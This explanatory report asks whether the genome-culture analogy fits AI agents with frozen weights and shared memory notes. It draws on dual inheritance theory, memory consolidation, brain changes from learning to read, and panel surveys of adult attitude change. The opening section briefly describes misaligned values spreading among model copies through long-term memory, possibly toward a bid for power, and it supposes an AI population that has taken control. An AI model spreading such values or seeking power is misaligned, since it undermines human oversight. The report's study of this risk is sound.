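# Lifelong brain plasticity and frozen AI weights: where the analogy between genes and culture breaks

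## What the analogy says and where plasticity breaks it

Over the past ten thousand years, human culture (the beliefs, values, skills and habits that people learn from one another) has changed enormously, while the human genome has changed comparatively little. Some people see a similar arrangement in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. The numbers inside the model, called weights, stay fixed while it is in use, but an agent can save notes, reread them later and share them with other agents. A group of agents might in this way develop habits, and perhaps values, that nobody trained into the model. The genome-culture analogy compares the fixed model to the genome and the changing notes to culture.

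People ask how far the analogy holds because they want to know whether the values of an AI population that had taken control would stay the same. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how values could change even before a takeover. A value held by a few running copies of a model could spread to the rest through long-term memory, and might lead to a bid for power.

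Learning a new custom physically changes a person's brain, because experience changes the strength and number of connections between neurons. This synaptic plasticity continues throughout life. A model with frozen weights has no counterpart to it, which may break the analogy.

### Genes and culture as two inheritance systems

The human half of the comparison comes from dual inheritance theory, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began to develop in the 1970s. It holds that people inherit from both genes and culture, and that each changes by its own rules. Culture here means information that people learn from others and that affects their behaviour. Richerson and Boyd give an example in *Culture Is Essential*. Many toxic plants taste bitter to humans, so people learn to avoid them, but willow bark is both bitter and medicinal. Once somebody discovers this and tells others, a whole population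 can start taking willow bark without any change in the genes for taste.

People also pass on genes and culture differently. Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, point out that parents pass on their genes once, at conception, whereas teaching a child takes years. Mother and father need not contribute equally to a child's culture. People can pass ideas to strangers, and what someone has already learned affects what they learn next. So a trait that helps ideas spread may not help genes spread. Celibate priesthoods are a possible example.

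Boyd and Richerson turned this conflict into a small mathematical model. Let *g* stand for a person's genes and *c* for their culture, and suppose that the two together fix the person's behaviour. Behaviour then determines a genetic fitness *G*(*g*, *c*), the number of offspring, and a cultural fitness *C*(*g*, *c*), which measures how well the person's culture propagates itself. Selection on genes moves *g* in whatever direction raises *G*. Selection on culture moves *c* in whatever direction raises *C*. The system comes to rest only where no small change in *g* would raise *G* and no small change in *c* would raise *C*:

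∂*G*/∂*g* = 0 and ∂*C*/∂*c* = 0

Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. *G* is generally not highest there unless the two kinds of fitness peak at the same place, so a particular custom can persist even if it lowers genetic fitness. But genes also control the capacity for culture, and in the model that capacity survives only if culture increases genetic fitness on average.

In 1978, the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He thought the leash was very long, but that values would eventually be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. In *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture*, Lumsden and Wilson (1982) proposed a mechanism. Genes shape the developing brain so that people perceive, remember and prefer some things more readily than others. These biases, which Lumsden and Wilson call epigenetic rules, make some cultural patterns more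 probable than others without dictating any single one.

*Genes, Mind and Culture* (Maddox, Wilson and colleagues, 1984) prints a BBC discussion in which Wilson offered colour words as an example. When speakers of twenty languages marked their colour terms on a chart of the spectrum, the terms clustered near the middles of blue, green, yellow and red rather than at the boundaries. Researchers in New Guinea then offered invented colour vocabularies to people who had few colour words of their own. The learners preferred vocabularies that centred on the same four regions. They took twice as long to learn words for the boundaries and remembered them less well.

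Colour is a favourable case for the leash, since the visual system divides the spectrum into those regions. The evidence is thinner for norms and values. In the same discussion, the philosopher Anthony Quinton complained that nothing could refute the theory, because Wilson counted even complete indifference between two customs as something the genes encode. Holmes Rolston, in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, objected that the possible connections between neurons far outnumber the genes, so genes cannot specify them all, and evolution must have favoured brains that are easy to teach. That seems right as an objection to the idea that genes control each custom separately, but it has less force against the idea that they set a few broad biases, which would not need many genes.

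### A model, its weights and its notes

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds to input. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time, over a vast quantity of text and many practice tasks, to improve the outputs. The developer then deploys the model, or puts it to use, and normally stops changing the weights, which are now called frozen. What the model produces next depends on those weights, on its context window, which is the text it can read at one time, and in many systems on a little randomness in the choice of words. Yesterday's conversation has no effect today unless something puts it back into the window.

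A memory store, which consists of files or a database outside the model, carries information from one session to the next without changing the model's weights. For example, an agent that runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, might spend several weeks on one piece of software. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a routine for such work. When a session begins, the agent has its instructions but no record of the day before. The instructions tell it to look first in its memory directory, where it finds a progress log and a checklist of features, and it takes up the next feature on the list. It adds to the files as it works, because it may lose the contents of its context window at any moment. Before the session ends, it writes down what it has finished and what remains. The next day, the agent starts with a fresh context window and exactly the same weights, reads the log and carries on.

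A progress log is hardly culture, but the same folder can hold customs. One sample file in Anthropic's documentation tells the agent always to address customers by their first name. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, also writes notes for itself from its users' corrections and preferences, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. And several agents can share one store, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains. Once an agent follows a custom because another agent wrote it down, the file holds culture in Boyd and Richerson's sense, or something very near it. (Their definition speaks of members of the same species, which copies of one model are only by courtesy.)

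This requires very little machinery. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents no context beyond the current turn, so anything the agents carried forward had to pass through messages or a shared text store that steadily decayed. The agents still cooperated, developed ways of managing the store, and produced complex cultural artifacts that kept evolving, all without top-down design. The experiment shows that text alone can carry a tradition, although an evolving artifact is not yet a value.

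### The argument against the analogy

If the analogy holds, human history suggests that AI values could change greatly. The same human genome has supported societies that practised slavery and societies that abolished it, so the same weights might support values just as far apart. In terms of the 1976 model, freezing the weights holds *g* constant while *c* changes, much as *g* hardly changes over a few human generations.

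1. The human genome and a model's weights both stay fixed, or nearly so, while culture changes.
2. Humans also store culture in their synapses, which go on changing for life.
3. A deployed agent stores new culture only in text outside its weights.
4. Where a population stores its culture affects how that culture drifts.
5. Therefore the record of human cultural change is a poor guide to drift among AI agents.

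The analogy is right only about premise 1, and even that needs qualifying. Lumsden and Wilson estimated that some genetic evolution of the brain can occur within thirty or forty generations, or about a thousand years. The geneticist John Turner, in the discussion that Maddox and colleagues printed, replied that genetic change should slow almost to zero when culture changes very fast. AI developers release new weights far more often than once in a thousand years, so evidence about what happens at an update is relevant to how long premise 1 stays true of a given AI population. Studies of how a learner's fixed starting bias limits what it can pass on are relevant to how much a fixed genome or fixed weights would constrain culture in the meantime.

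Whether weights are the right counterpart for a genome is also disputable. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, pairs the genome with the code that engineers write to train a model, a human lifetime of learning with the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained model. Midler and Vazquez (2026) likewise discuss evolution as optimising the starting condition of a network that then learns. This pairing surely gives a better account of where weights come from, since trained weights already contain a great deal of human culture and a genome contains none. But weights are still a good enough counterpart for a genome when the subject is drift after deployment, which turns on which part stays fixed. If anything, Byrnes's pairing strengthens the objection from plasticity. He stresses that human learning edits the brain every second,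 even mid-conversation, and that a person without this editing would be like an amnesiac.

Neuroscience and survey research can test premise 2. Brain scans of people who learn to read can show whether a cultural skill leaves physical traces, and surveys that follow the same adults for decades can show whether values keep changing after youth. The word "also" in the premise matters because humans store culture outside their brains too. Turchin recounts a workshop dispute about this in *What's Cultural Genotype?*. Boyd argued that culture must reside in brains, since people had culture long before they had books. David Sloan Wilson, another evolutionary theorist, answered that a sacred text can fill the same role, because believers copy it faithfully and it strongly affects their behavior.

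The useful evidence for premise 3 is what a frozen model can and cannot pick up while in use. A reader's comment under Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* asserts that models have "zero neuroplasticity" after training, and dismisses in-context learning, the change in behaviour caused by text in the context window, as far too weak to matter. *AI identity is not tied to its model* gives context a much larger role. It concludes from observing Moltbook, a website where AI agents post to one another, that agents seem to identify with their context more than with their weights. A reply to it rejects the further suggestion that context determines much of an agent's values, arguing that context works like an environment, which changes which actions make sense but leaves the underlying drives alone. If that is correct, notes could change an agent's conduct a good deal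 without changing the values it acquired in training.

Most of the disagreement should be about premise 4. In the 1976 model, *c* is a quantity, and the model is the same whether *c* is stored in a synapse or a file. Turchin defends roughly this view, arguing that people copy the behaviour they observe, so how a brain encodes it hardly matters to cultural evolution. But Boyd and Richerson also give a reason to think that the medium matters. Any physical code picks up random errors in storage and copying, and the message will decay unless some process removes them. A person who imitates a neighbour has to rebuild the custom from what the neighbour visibly does, while an agent that opens a file gets the earlier wording exactly, although it may still misread it or rewrite it badly. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that follow text and norms through groups of agents, and from comparisons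 between files and human memory as stores.

Even if every premise holds, we can conclude only that the analogy is a poor guide to AI drift. AI drift might be more or less tightly bound than human drift.

### Range, speed and return

"Tightly bound" can mean at least three things. One is range, or how far drift can go. The American North and South drew most of their settlers from the British Isles and nearby parts of Europe, so genes are an unlikely explanation for differences between them. Yet Richerson and Boyd describe an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had a very large man walk straight at people in a narrow hall. Northerners stepped aside at six feet, whether or not they had just been insulted. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they hadn't been insulted and at three feet if they had. The difference between the two populations' norms is an example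 of range, and Nisbett and Cohen trace it to a culture of honour that herding families brought with them.

Drift can be fast. Richerson and Boyd write that in the last 800,000 years, people living in a climate like Madrid's could find themselves in one like Scandinavia's a hundred years later. A hundred years is three or four generations, about a tenth of the time that Lumsden and Wilson allow for noticeable genetic change in the brain. A population that copies its luckier or cleverer members can adjust in time.

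Return is whether behaviour goes back to its starting point when the pressure or the memory is removed. Suppose an agent's notes have gradually made it curt with customers. If its owner deletes the notes, the agent will behave in its next session as it did on its first day, because the weights never changed. Redwood Research points out that developers can nearly always reset an AI to its initial state in this way. Nobody can do the same to a town with a code of honour. These measures can vary independently, so a population of agents might drift quickly, stay within a narrow range and return completely after a reset.

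The word "drift" also has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, cultural drift is cumulative change in a population's norms and values that nobody planned, whatever its cause. Robin Hanson uses the term about as broadly in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. Biologists use "drift" more narrowly, as do Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues in *Machine culture*, where they list it among the processes that change culture without selection. In this report, "sampling drift" means drift in this narrower sense, the part of cultural drift that comes from chance in who copies what.

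Suppose that ten agents each start the day by copying one of yesterday's ten notes, picked at random. The chance that nobody copies a given note is (9/10)¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, however good the note is. If this continues, every note will eventually descend from a single original, and a habit that began in three of the ten notes has a three in ten chance of taking over. This random drift weakens as the population grows, because luck averages out over many copiers. But adding agents doesn't remove a bias they all share. If all ten run on the same weights and slightly prefer polite notes, a thousand such agents will prefer them too.

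## How human brains store culture

According to premise 2 of the argument against the analogy, humans also store culture in their synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. A synapse's strength affects how much of one neuron's activity reaches the next, much as a weight does in an artificial network. If the premise is right, learning a custom changes the human equivalent of a model's weights.

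### From a single evening to a lasting trace

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain how an experience could become lasting knowledge. They imagine someone watching Neil Armstrong step onto the moon, live on television, at a family reunion for a grandfather's seventieth birthday. The scene produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. This activity changes the connections among the neurons involved, but one viewing changes them too little for the person to recall the scene later.

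The hippocampus, a much smaller structure deep in the brain, makes up for this. It receives a compressed version of the pattern, and its connections change substantially after one or a few exposures. The probable mechanism is long-term potentiation, which researchers have studied in animals since 1973. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active at almost the same time, the synapse strengthens and can stay stronger for days or weeks. Later, a fragment of the scene, such as Armstrong's name, reactivates the whole pattern in the hippocampus, and return pathways recreate it in the neocortex.

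Each time this happens, in conversation, idle reminiscence or sleep, the neocortical connections shift a little further. Armstrong's words come up in every retelling and the birthday party in only a few, so the small changes accumulate mostly for the words. This transfer of recent, fragile memories into slower and more lasting storage is called consolidation. Eventually, the person knows what Armstrong said without relying on the hippocampus, and may not remember where they heard it.

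People probably also retain customs after forgetting how they learned them. For example, if several relatives tell a child off for talking with a full mouth, the child eventually remembers the rule but none of the dinners. This affects whether a brain can return to its state before it learned the custom, because by then nobody could remove the rule by removing the memory of learning it.

One of the experiments that McClelland and colleagues rely on involves social learning. Rats tended to choose a food after meeting another rat that had eaten it. If the experimenter damaged their hippocampal system within a day of the meeting, they chose at random, but if he waited longer, they kept much more of the preference. Simple fading cannot explain why older memories survived the damage better than fresh ones, so the memories must have moved or changed form in the meantime.

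A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. McClelland and colleagues fitted the results with a simple model, and a version that ignores forgetting in the neocortex needs only two quantities. Let *H* be the strength of the hippocampal trace and *N* the strength of the neocortical one. The hippocampal trace fades at a rate *a*, and while it lasts, it builds up the neocortical trace at a rate *k*:

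d*H*/d*t* = −*aH* and d*N*/d*t* = *kH*

If *H* starts at 1 and *N* at 0, then after time *t* the neocortex holds *N* = (*k*/*a*)(1 − e^(−*at*)). Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.05 per day and *k* is 0.01 per day. If the hippocampus is damaged after one day, the neocortical trace is about 1 per cent as strong as the original memory. After thirty days, it is about 16 per cent as strong. In humans the process can be very slow. Some patients with severe damage lose memories reaching back fifteen years or more but keep older ones.

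Recordings from rats support the idea that the brain replays its memories. According to *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, hippocampal neurons that fire together while a rat explores a space tend to fire together again when it later sleeps. Disrupting the bursts of activity in which replay occurs can worsen the rat's later performance, and prolonging them can improve it.

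The neocortex learns slowly, which can keep new knowledge from damaging old knowledge. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes an artificial network that has gradually learned a large vocabulary. Teaching the network one new word quickly and by itself damages other words that depend on the same connections, a problem called catastrophic interference. A brain can avoid this by keeping the new word in the hippocampus and gradually mixing it into the neocortex among the old ones. Davis and Gaskell (2009), in *A complementary systems account of word learning*, reviewed behavioural and brain-imaging studies of adults and found evidence that people become familiar with a new word quickly and then consolidate it slowly.

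Neuroscientists have since revised parts of the original theory. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a review from October 2026, describes consolidation more as a transformation of the memory than as a move from one place to another, and notes that the hippocampus can stay involved for a long time. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reports that people can pick up general patterns within minutes, a task the original theory assigned to the slow neocortex. These revisions affect where and how fast the brain stores a general pattern, but give no reason to doubt that it does so by changing connections.

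### What the genome can specify

Genes build the hippocampus and the neocortex, so in principle they could also build in some of what people value. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that they can do so only in a limited way, and starts from a problem in AI. Suppose that engineers want an AI that values trees. Before training, they cannot write code that finds and rewards the AI's concept of a tree, because they do not know which part of the network will encode it.

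According to the essay, genes are limited in a similar way. The neocortex probably starts out more or less random, and even the broad area that processes language varies between people. So genes cannot lay down a circuit that becomes active exactly when somebody thinks about death, their family, or cheating on a partner. They can, however, attach circuits to inputs whose location is fixed in advance. For instance, they could connect a crude detector of cute faces to the nerve cells leaving the retina and have it trigger a feeling of reward. They can also set the general rules by which the brain learns.

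People blind from birth develop a very different brain layout, which the essay cites as evidence against the idea that concepts settle in places regular enough for genes to locate them. If concern for others depended on a circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person, the circuit would miss that concept in a blind person's brain, and their concern for others would suffer. The author put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

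A commenter on the essay objected that evolution had built circuits for fear and other bodily states long before the neocortex. The neocortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are tied to those older circuits from the start. Thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is enough to trigger the old fear response. The author expected that some of this happens but asked for evidence that it applies to abstract concepts.

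The two positions seem closer than the exchange suggests. Genes can supply the fear and its connections to the body, but they could not have supplied the concept of a pistol, which a person has to learn before the thought of one can be frightening. On either view, genes supply biases like Lumsden and Wilson's epigenetic rules, and experience supplies the concepts that the values are about.

Midler and Vazquez simulated how evolution might favour good learners without supplying the knowledge. In each generation, they had a population of small neural networks practise a task and selected those that did best afterwards. They bred the next generation from the winners' pre-practice weights, so nothing a network learned could pass to its offspring. After 4,000 generations, new networks were still bad at sorting items by their attributes before training, but they needed only 148 rounds of training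 to master the task, compared with 1,597 for networks without this ancestry. The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete, and the networks were tiny, so the result is best taken as a demonstration that this can happen. Midler and Vazquez accept that evolution hardwires some complex behaviour, and much of a fruit fly's brain follows a fixed plan.

### Learning to read

*Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability* points out that writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for it. Yet people who can read, in any script, have a small patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words. Adults who never learned to read lack this characteristic response. A cultural skill therefore changes much the same part of the brain in millions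 of people, even though they have no gene for reading.

In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) tracked the development of the patch of cortex that responds to written words. They scanned ten French six-year-olds about every two months, from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, and scanned eight of them again a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies, and pressed a button whenever they saw the cartoon character Waldo. The task did not require them to read aloud or pay particular attention to the words.

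In the first two scans, around the start of school, no area responded more to words than to the other pictures. A response specific to words appeared in some language-related areas about two months into the school year, and in the word form area after about four. Eight of the ten children eventually had a clear response in the word form area, and the other two had weaker signs of one. The response first appeared in its adult position and stayed there. Regions towards the top and front of the brain became active early in the year and then less active, which fits the move from spelling words out with effort to reading fluently.

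The children were also getting older, but reading speed predicted their response to words even after Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues controlled for age. They also cite a comparison of six-year-olds in which only those who had already taught themselves to read had the specialised area. Their own study was small, with ten children selected for being able to lie still.

Adults change too, though perhaps more slowly than children. In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) recruited Hindi speakers from two villages near Lucknow in northern India. The participants were about thirty on average, nearly all women, and had never been to school. A professional teacher taught 21 of them to read the Devanagari script over six months, while nine others had no lessons. The taught group recognised about 10 letters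 before the lessons and about 34 after, and the number of words they could read on a test rose from about one to about seven. The untaught group did not improve.

Everyone lay in the scanner without a task before and after the lessons. In the taught group, but not the untaught group, activity in parts of the brainstem and thalamus that help direct the eyes and attention became more closely synchronised with activity in the visual cortex. People whose synchronisation increased more also tended to gain more letter knowledge, with a correlation of 0.40.

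These results call for some caution. Of the 51 people who began, 18 dropped out of the scanning for unknown reasons, and the researchers excluded three more because of poor scans. The untaught group shrank from 23 to nine. The researchers knew who was in which group, and the untaught group did nothing in place of the lessons. Skeide and colleagues acknowledge that practice with any intricate set of symbols might have had the same effect.

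A randomised trial deals with part of this problem by teaching the comparison group something else. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) assigned 48 American children aged about five to one of two summer camps. Both camps ran three hours a day for two weeks, with the same teachers and the same balance of instruction and play. One taught letters and their sounds, while the other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening without any text. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields that the children's brains produced in response to words, faces and cars.

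After only thirty hours of teaching, responses in the word form area had changed differently in the two groups, so the difference must have come from what they were taught. Most of it came from a weaker response to words in the children who had practised spoken language, which no theory had predicted. The letter group's response rose only slightly, and neither group yet had an area that preferred words. Two weeks of teaching seems to change how the visual cortex responds without yet producing a reading area.

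None of these researchers observed a synapse. Scanners record blood flow or magnetic fields from very large numbers of neurons at once, so linking their results to synapses depends on the wider evidence about how brains learn. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports two findings consistent with changes at synapses. In the paper's own data, men with eight or more years of schooling had no more neurons in the hippocampal region than men with four or fewer. In another team's study, people who had learned to read as adults had more grey matter in several language and visual areas than people who could not read. Extra branches and synapses on existing neurons could account for that difference.

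Reading is also a skill, whereas the analogy is mostly about values. Nobody has tracked how learning a value changes the brain, as Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues did for reading, partly because researchers can't run a camp that teaches loyalty to one group of children and spelling to another. But a value that lasts for decades must have a lasting physical basis, and connections between neurons are the only serious candidate. How easily those connections change in adulthood is much less certain.

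### Whether reading displaces something else

If the brain had to erase an old ability to learn each new custom, its earlier contents would severely limit human culture. The neuronal recycling hypothesis, which Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, included a similar idea. It proposes that a cultural skill takes over a circuit that evolved for a similar purpose. In its strong form, it predicts that as an area's response to words grows, its response to faces or objects should shrink.

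Dehaene's later work with children is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. The patch of cortex that came to prefer words had never responded much to faces. It had responded weakly to tools, and still did after the children learned to read. The areas for faces, houses and bodies kept their size and position. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues now propose that the response to words develops in cortex that is still uncommitted when school begins. In a child who never goes to school, responses to faces and tools gradually spread into that cortex. Reading would then block the growth of other functions without removing existing ones.

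Yeatman and colleagues found no trade-off either. Among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words grew most also tended to have a growing response to faces, the opposite of what would be expected if the two competed. Alertness could explain this, since a child who is more awake at the second recording will respond more to everything. *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared adults who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate and found that reading had not harmed the areas for faces, houses or tools. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, describes the word area as lying on top of neighbouring areas while still responding to what they respond to.

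Other results do point to competition, at least over longer periods. Yeatman and colleagues cite a study that followed children through elementary school and found that some cortex that had responded to limbs came to respond to words instead. Readers also tend to process faces more in the right hemisphere. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes one explanation, in which words and faces both need cortex that receives sharp central vision. Under this account, words have the advantage on the left, where the language areas are, so faces shift to the right. In April 2026, *Category specificity in holistic processing* described the question as still disputed.

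The revised hypothesis fits most of this evidence. Over weeks and months, new learning seems to settle beside or on top of older learning, and over years it affects what else can develop. The hypothesis also suggests that genes and culture play different roles. Inherited anatomy strongly influences where in the brain reading develops, while the script and everything written in it come from other people. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues suggest that anatomy has also influenced culture, and that scripts moved from pictures towards abstract shapes because such shapes suit the available cortex.

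### Memory in brains and memory in symbols

People also keep culture outside their heads, as David Sloan Wilson's example of the sacred text showed. The psychologist Merlin Donald built a theory of human evolution around this. In *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, he distinguishes three memory systems that modern humans have and other primates lack. Two are biological, one for bodily skills and one for spoken language. The third is technological and consists of external symbols, such as writing. Donald calls an item in this third system an exogram, by analogy with "engram", a term for a memory trace in the brain.

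Memory traces inside and outside the brain have different strengths, but an external trace, or exogram, affects behaviour only when a brain takes it in. Donald treats literacy as a set of skills for working with the external store, and those skills are biological memories. In his 2015 lecture *Religion and the Rise of the Machine*, he said that the brain contributed the potential for rewiring and that culture "did the rewiring". So a society that kept all its books but stopped teaching children to read would soon lose most of what the books contained.

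Some parts of culture, such as accents, hardly fit into records at all. A linguist can transcribe Glaswegian speech in phonetic symbols precisely enough for a colleague to identify every vowel. But someone who memorises the transcript will still not sound Glaswegian, because it leaves out the practice that produces the accent. They have to listen, try, hear the difference and try again until their tongue makes the right movements without thought, and this gets harder with age.

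Siuda-Krzywicka, Bola and colleagues (2016), in *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, came close to testing this, though for another purpose. They taught 29 sighted adults, mostly teachers of blind people or students of that profession, to read Braille by touch. All but a few already knew the script by sight, and some of the teachers could even read it upside down, from looking at pupils' work across a desk. Braille dots carry the same information by touch as by sight, but none of the participants could read by touch at the start.

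The course took nine months, with about twenty minutes of blindfolded practice a day. By the end, the participants read about six words a minute on average. The best read 17 and some still could not read any, so knowing what every symbol meant had saved them very little work.

The participants developed a new response to Braille words in the visual word form area, but not in the areas for touch, where the researchers could have expected it. Connections between the word form area and the touch areas also grew stronger, most of all in people who were still improving quickly. To test whether the activity mattered for reading, Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues disrupted the word form area with magnetic pulses in nine of the participants as they read by touch. These participants made more mistakes with real words. Pulses to two other sites had no significant effect, but nine people were too few to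 establish that the effects differed between sites.

The adult brain can reorganise across two senses to learn a cultural skill. The skill exists only in people who have practised it, even if their library has books about it. Norms can only partly be written down, since a page can easily hold the rule "address elders first" but not the tone of voice that makes the greeting respectful.

Unlike a child with a book, a language model has already learned to read during training. A note can pass on any custom that the model has the skills to follow. A custom that requires a new skill is harder to pass on, and whether a note can supply that skill depends on how much a frozen model can learn from text.

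### Learned ways of learning

Culture may also change how people think and learn. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, compares beliefs, tools and techniques to grist, and the mental mechanisms that process them to mills. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that people acquire many of the mills from one another too, including language, imitation, causal reasoning, memory for past events and the ability to work out what others are thinking. She calls these mechanisms cognitive gadgets rather than instincts.

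Reading is the clearest example. Fluent readers recognize a word at a glance and can hardly help doing so, as if by instinct, but they all had to learn to read. Imitation is more controversial. A baby cannot see its own face, so it is hard to explain how it could match a smile it sees to a smile it makes. Heyes thinks babies learn the match through experience, for example when adults copy their expressions, which would mean that children learn how to imitate partly from the people they later imitate.

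The main objection to Heyes's theory is that cognitive gadgets may have started as cultural inventions but later become partly innate. Once everyone in a population depended on imitation, children who learned it more easily would have had an advantage, and over many generations selection would have favoured the genes that helped them. Biologists call this genetic accommodation. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes replies that accepting it would leave research on the origins of human thinking without empirical constraints. This worry is reasonable, because a theory that allows any mixture of genes and culture is compatible with almost any experiment.

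But her reply is about how to do research, and it doesn't rule out genetic accommodation. Midler and Vazquez's simulation shows that selection can greatly speed up learning even though the skill must still be learned after birth, which is the kind of mixture the objection describes. Humans have probably imitated one another for long enough for genes to respond, but they have been reading for far less time, so reading is a secure example of a gadget and the others remain in dispute.

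The human brain also differs from a folder of notes in that storing a skill can change how it takes in later information. When a child learns to read, the synaptic changes that store the skill also let the child learn from what other people have written, including values that nobody in the child's village shares. Notes written after deployment can change how a model approaches its next task, but the model still reads those notes, and all later ones, with the mechanisms it acquired in training.

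## How much adults' values and habits still change

Another part of premise 2 is that human synapses keep changing for life. Adults can clearly still learn, since the Indian villagers who took reading lessons were about thirty on average. But someone who learns a new script at thirty may have held the same views about religion or gender since their teens. If values mostly settle by early adulthood, an adult is more like a frozen model than the argument against the analogy implies.

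Changes in a society's opinions do not show how much individual adults change. In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Millions of people may have changed their minds, or the law's supporters may have died while younger people with other views grew up. To find out, researchers need panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions several times.

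### Active updating and settled dispositions

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how adults' opinions change. Under active updating, experience changes a person's view, and the change lasts until something else changes it again. For example, a man who thinks that working mothers are distant from their children might befriend one, revise his opinion, and still hold the revised opinion the next time somebody asks. Under settled dispositions, the friendship may shift his answer for a while, but he drifts back to a baseline that formed early in life.

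Let *y*ₜ be a person's answer in wave *t* of the survey, *U* the person's baseline, and *v*ₜ whatever influences the person at the time. The two accounts are then:

Active updating: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Settled dispositions: *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

Kiley and Vaisey combine them in one equation, which predicts the third answer from the first two:

E(*y*₃) = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

Here E(*y*₃) is the expected third answer and *α* is a constant. The coefficient *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and it is zero if people answer at random. *φ* is the share of the weight given to the second answer, with the rest going to the first. If dispositions are settled, both answers predict the baseline equally well, so *φ* is 0.5. If people update, the second answer already contains whatever still matters from the first, so *φ* moves towards 1.

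Suppose a woman answers 2 on a seven-point scale in 2006 and 6 in 2008, and for simplicity let *α* be 0 and *β* be 1. The best prediction for 2010 is 4, the average of her answers, if her dispositions are settled, and 6 if she is actively updating. If *φ* is 0.6, the prediction is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.4. A settled person's answers can still vary a lot, as long as the changes do not last.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. Each participant answered three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating on about 40 per cent of the questions, and for most questions *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6.

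One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of these people (129) would have repeated the new answer by chance in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This probably undercounts lasting change a little, because any lasting changers among the 257 leave fewer people to repeat the new answer by chance. Allowing for that gives about 37 people, still under 2 per cent of the sample.

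Lasting change was more common where something outside the person helped maintain it. People who start going to church make friends there, who make it easier to keep going. Changes of political party, which can involve public registration, lasted better than private shifts between liberal and conservative. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions.

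*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), by the same researchers, uses a statistical method that fits all three answers at once instead of predicting only the last. The test covers the original 183 questions, counted separately in each of three panels to make 536 sets of data, which the researchers describe as more than 500 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of the sets and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars or had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it.

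In both methods, someone who misreads a question in 2008 and answers properly in 2010 looks just like someone whose opinion shifted and returned, so such errors make people seem more settled than they are. The 2020 equation also cannot detect any event that moves everybody equally, because *α* absorbs it. This second problem looks minor over four years, since Vaisey and Kiley found that a version with no overall shift fitted 83 per cent of the sets acceptably, but four years is a small part of adult life.

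### What longer panels add

The main reply, Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), used 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like from six panels in five countries, some covering more than three decades. It modelled each person's answers as a straight line with its own starting point and slope, so that people could move slowly in different directions. This model fitted better than settled dispositions for 297 of the measures, while settled dispositions fitted better for 112. Active updating in the strict sense, where only the latest answer matters, did not fit best for any measure.

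Lersch attributes the change to people adapting as they enter new roles and surroundings, for instance by becoming parents. He did not measure those events directly, so his results are better evidence that adults change than of why they do.

The changes were also small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. At that pace, someone who moved in one direction for fifty years would shift by 0.35 standard deviations, enough to go from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile. That shift would be noticeable but too small to turn a typical believer into a typical atheist.

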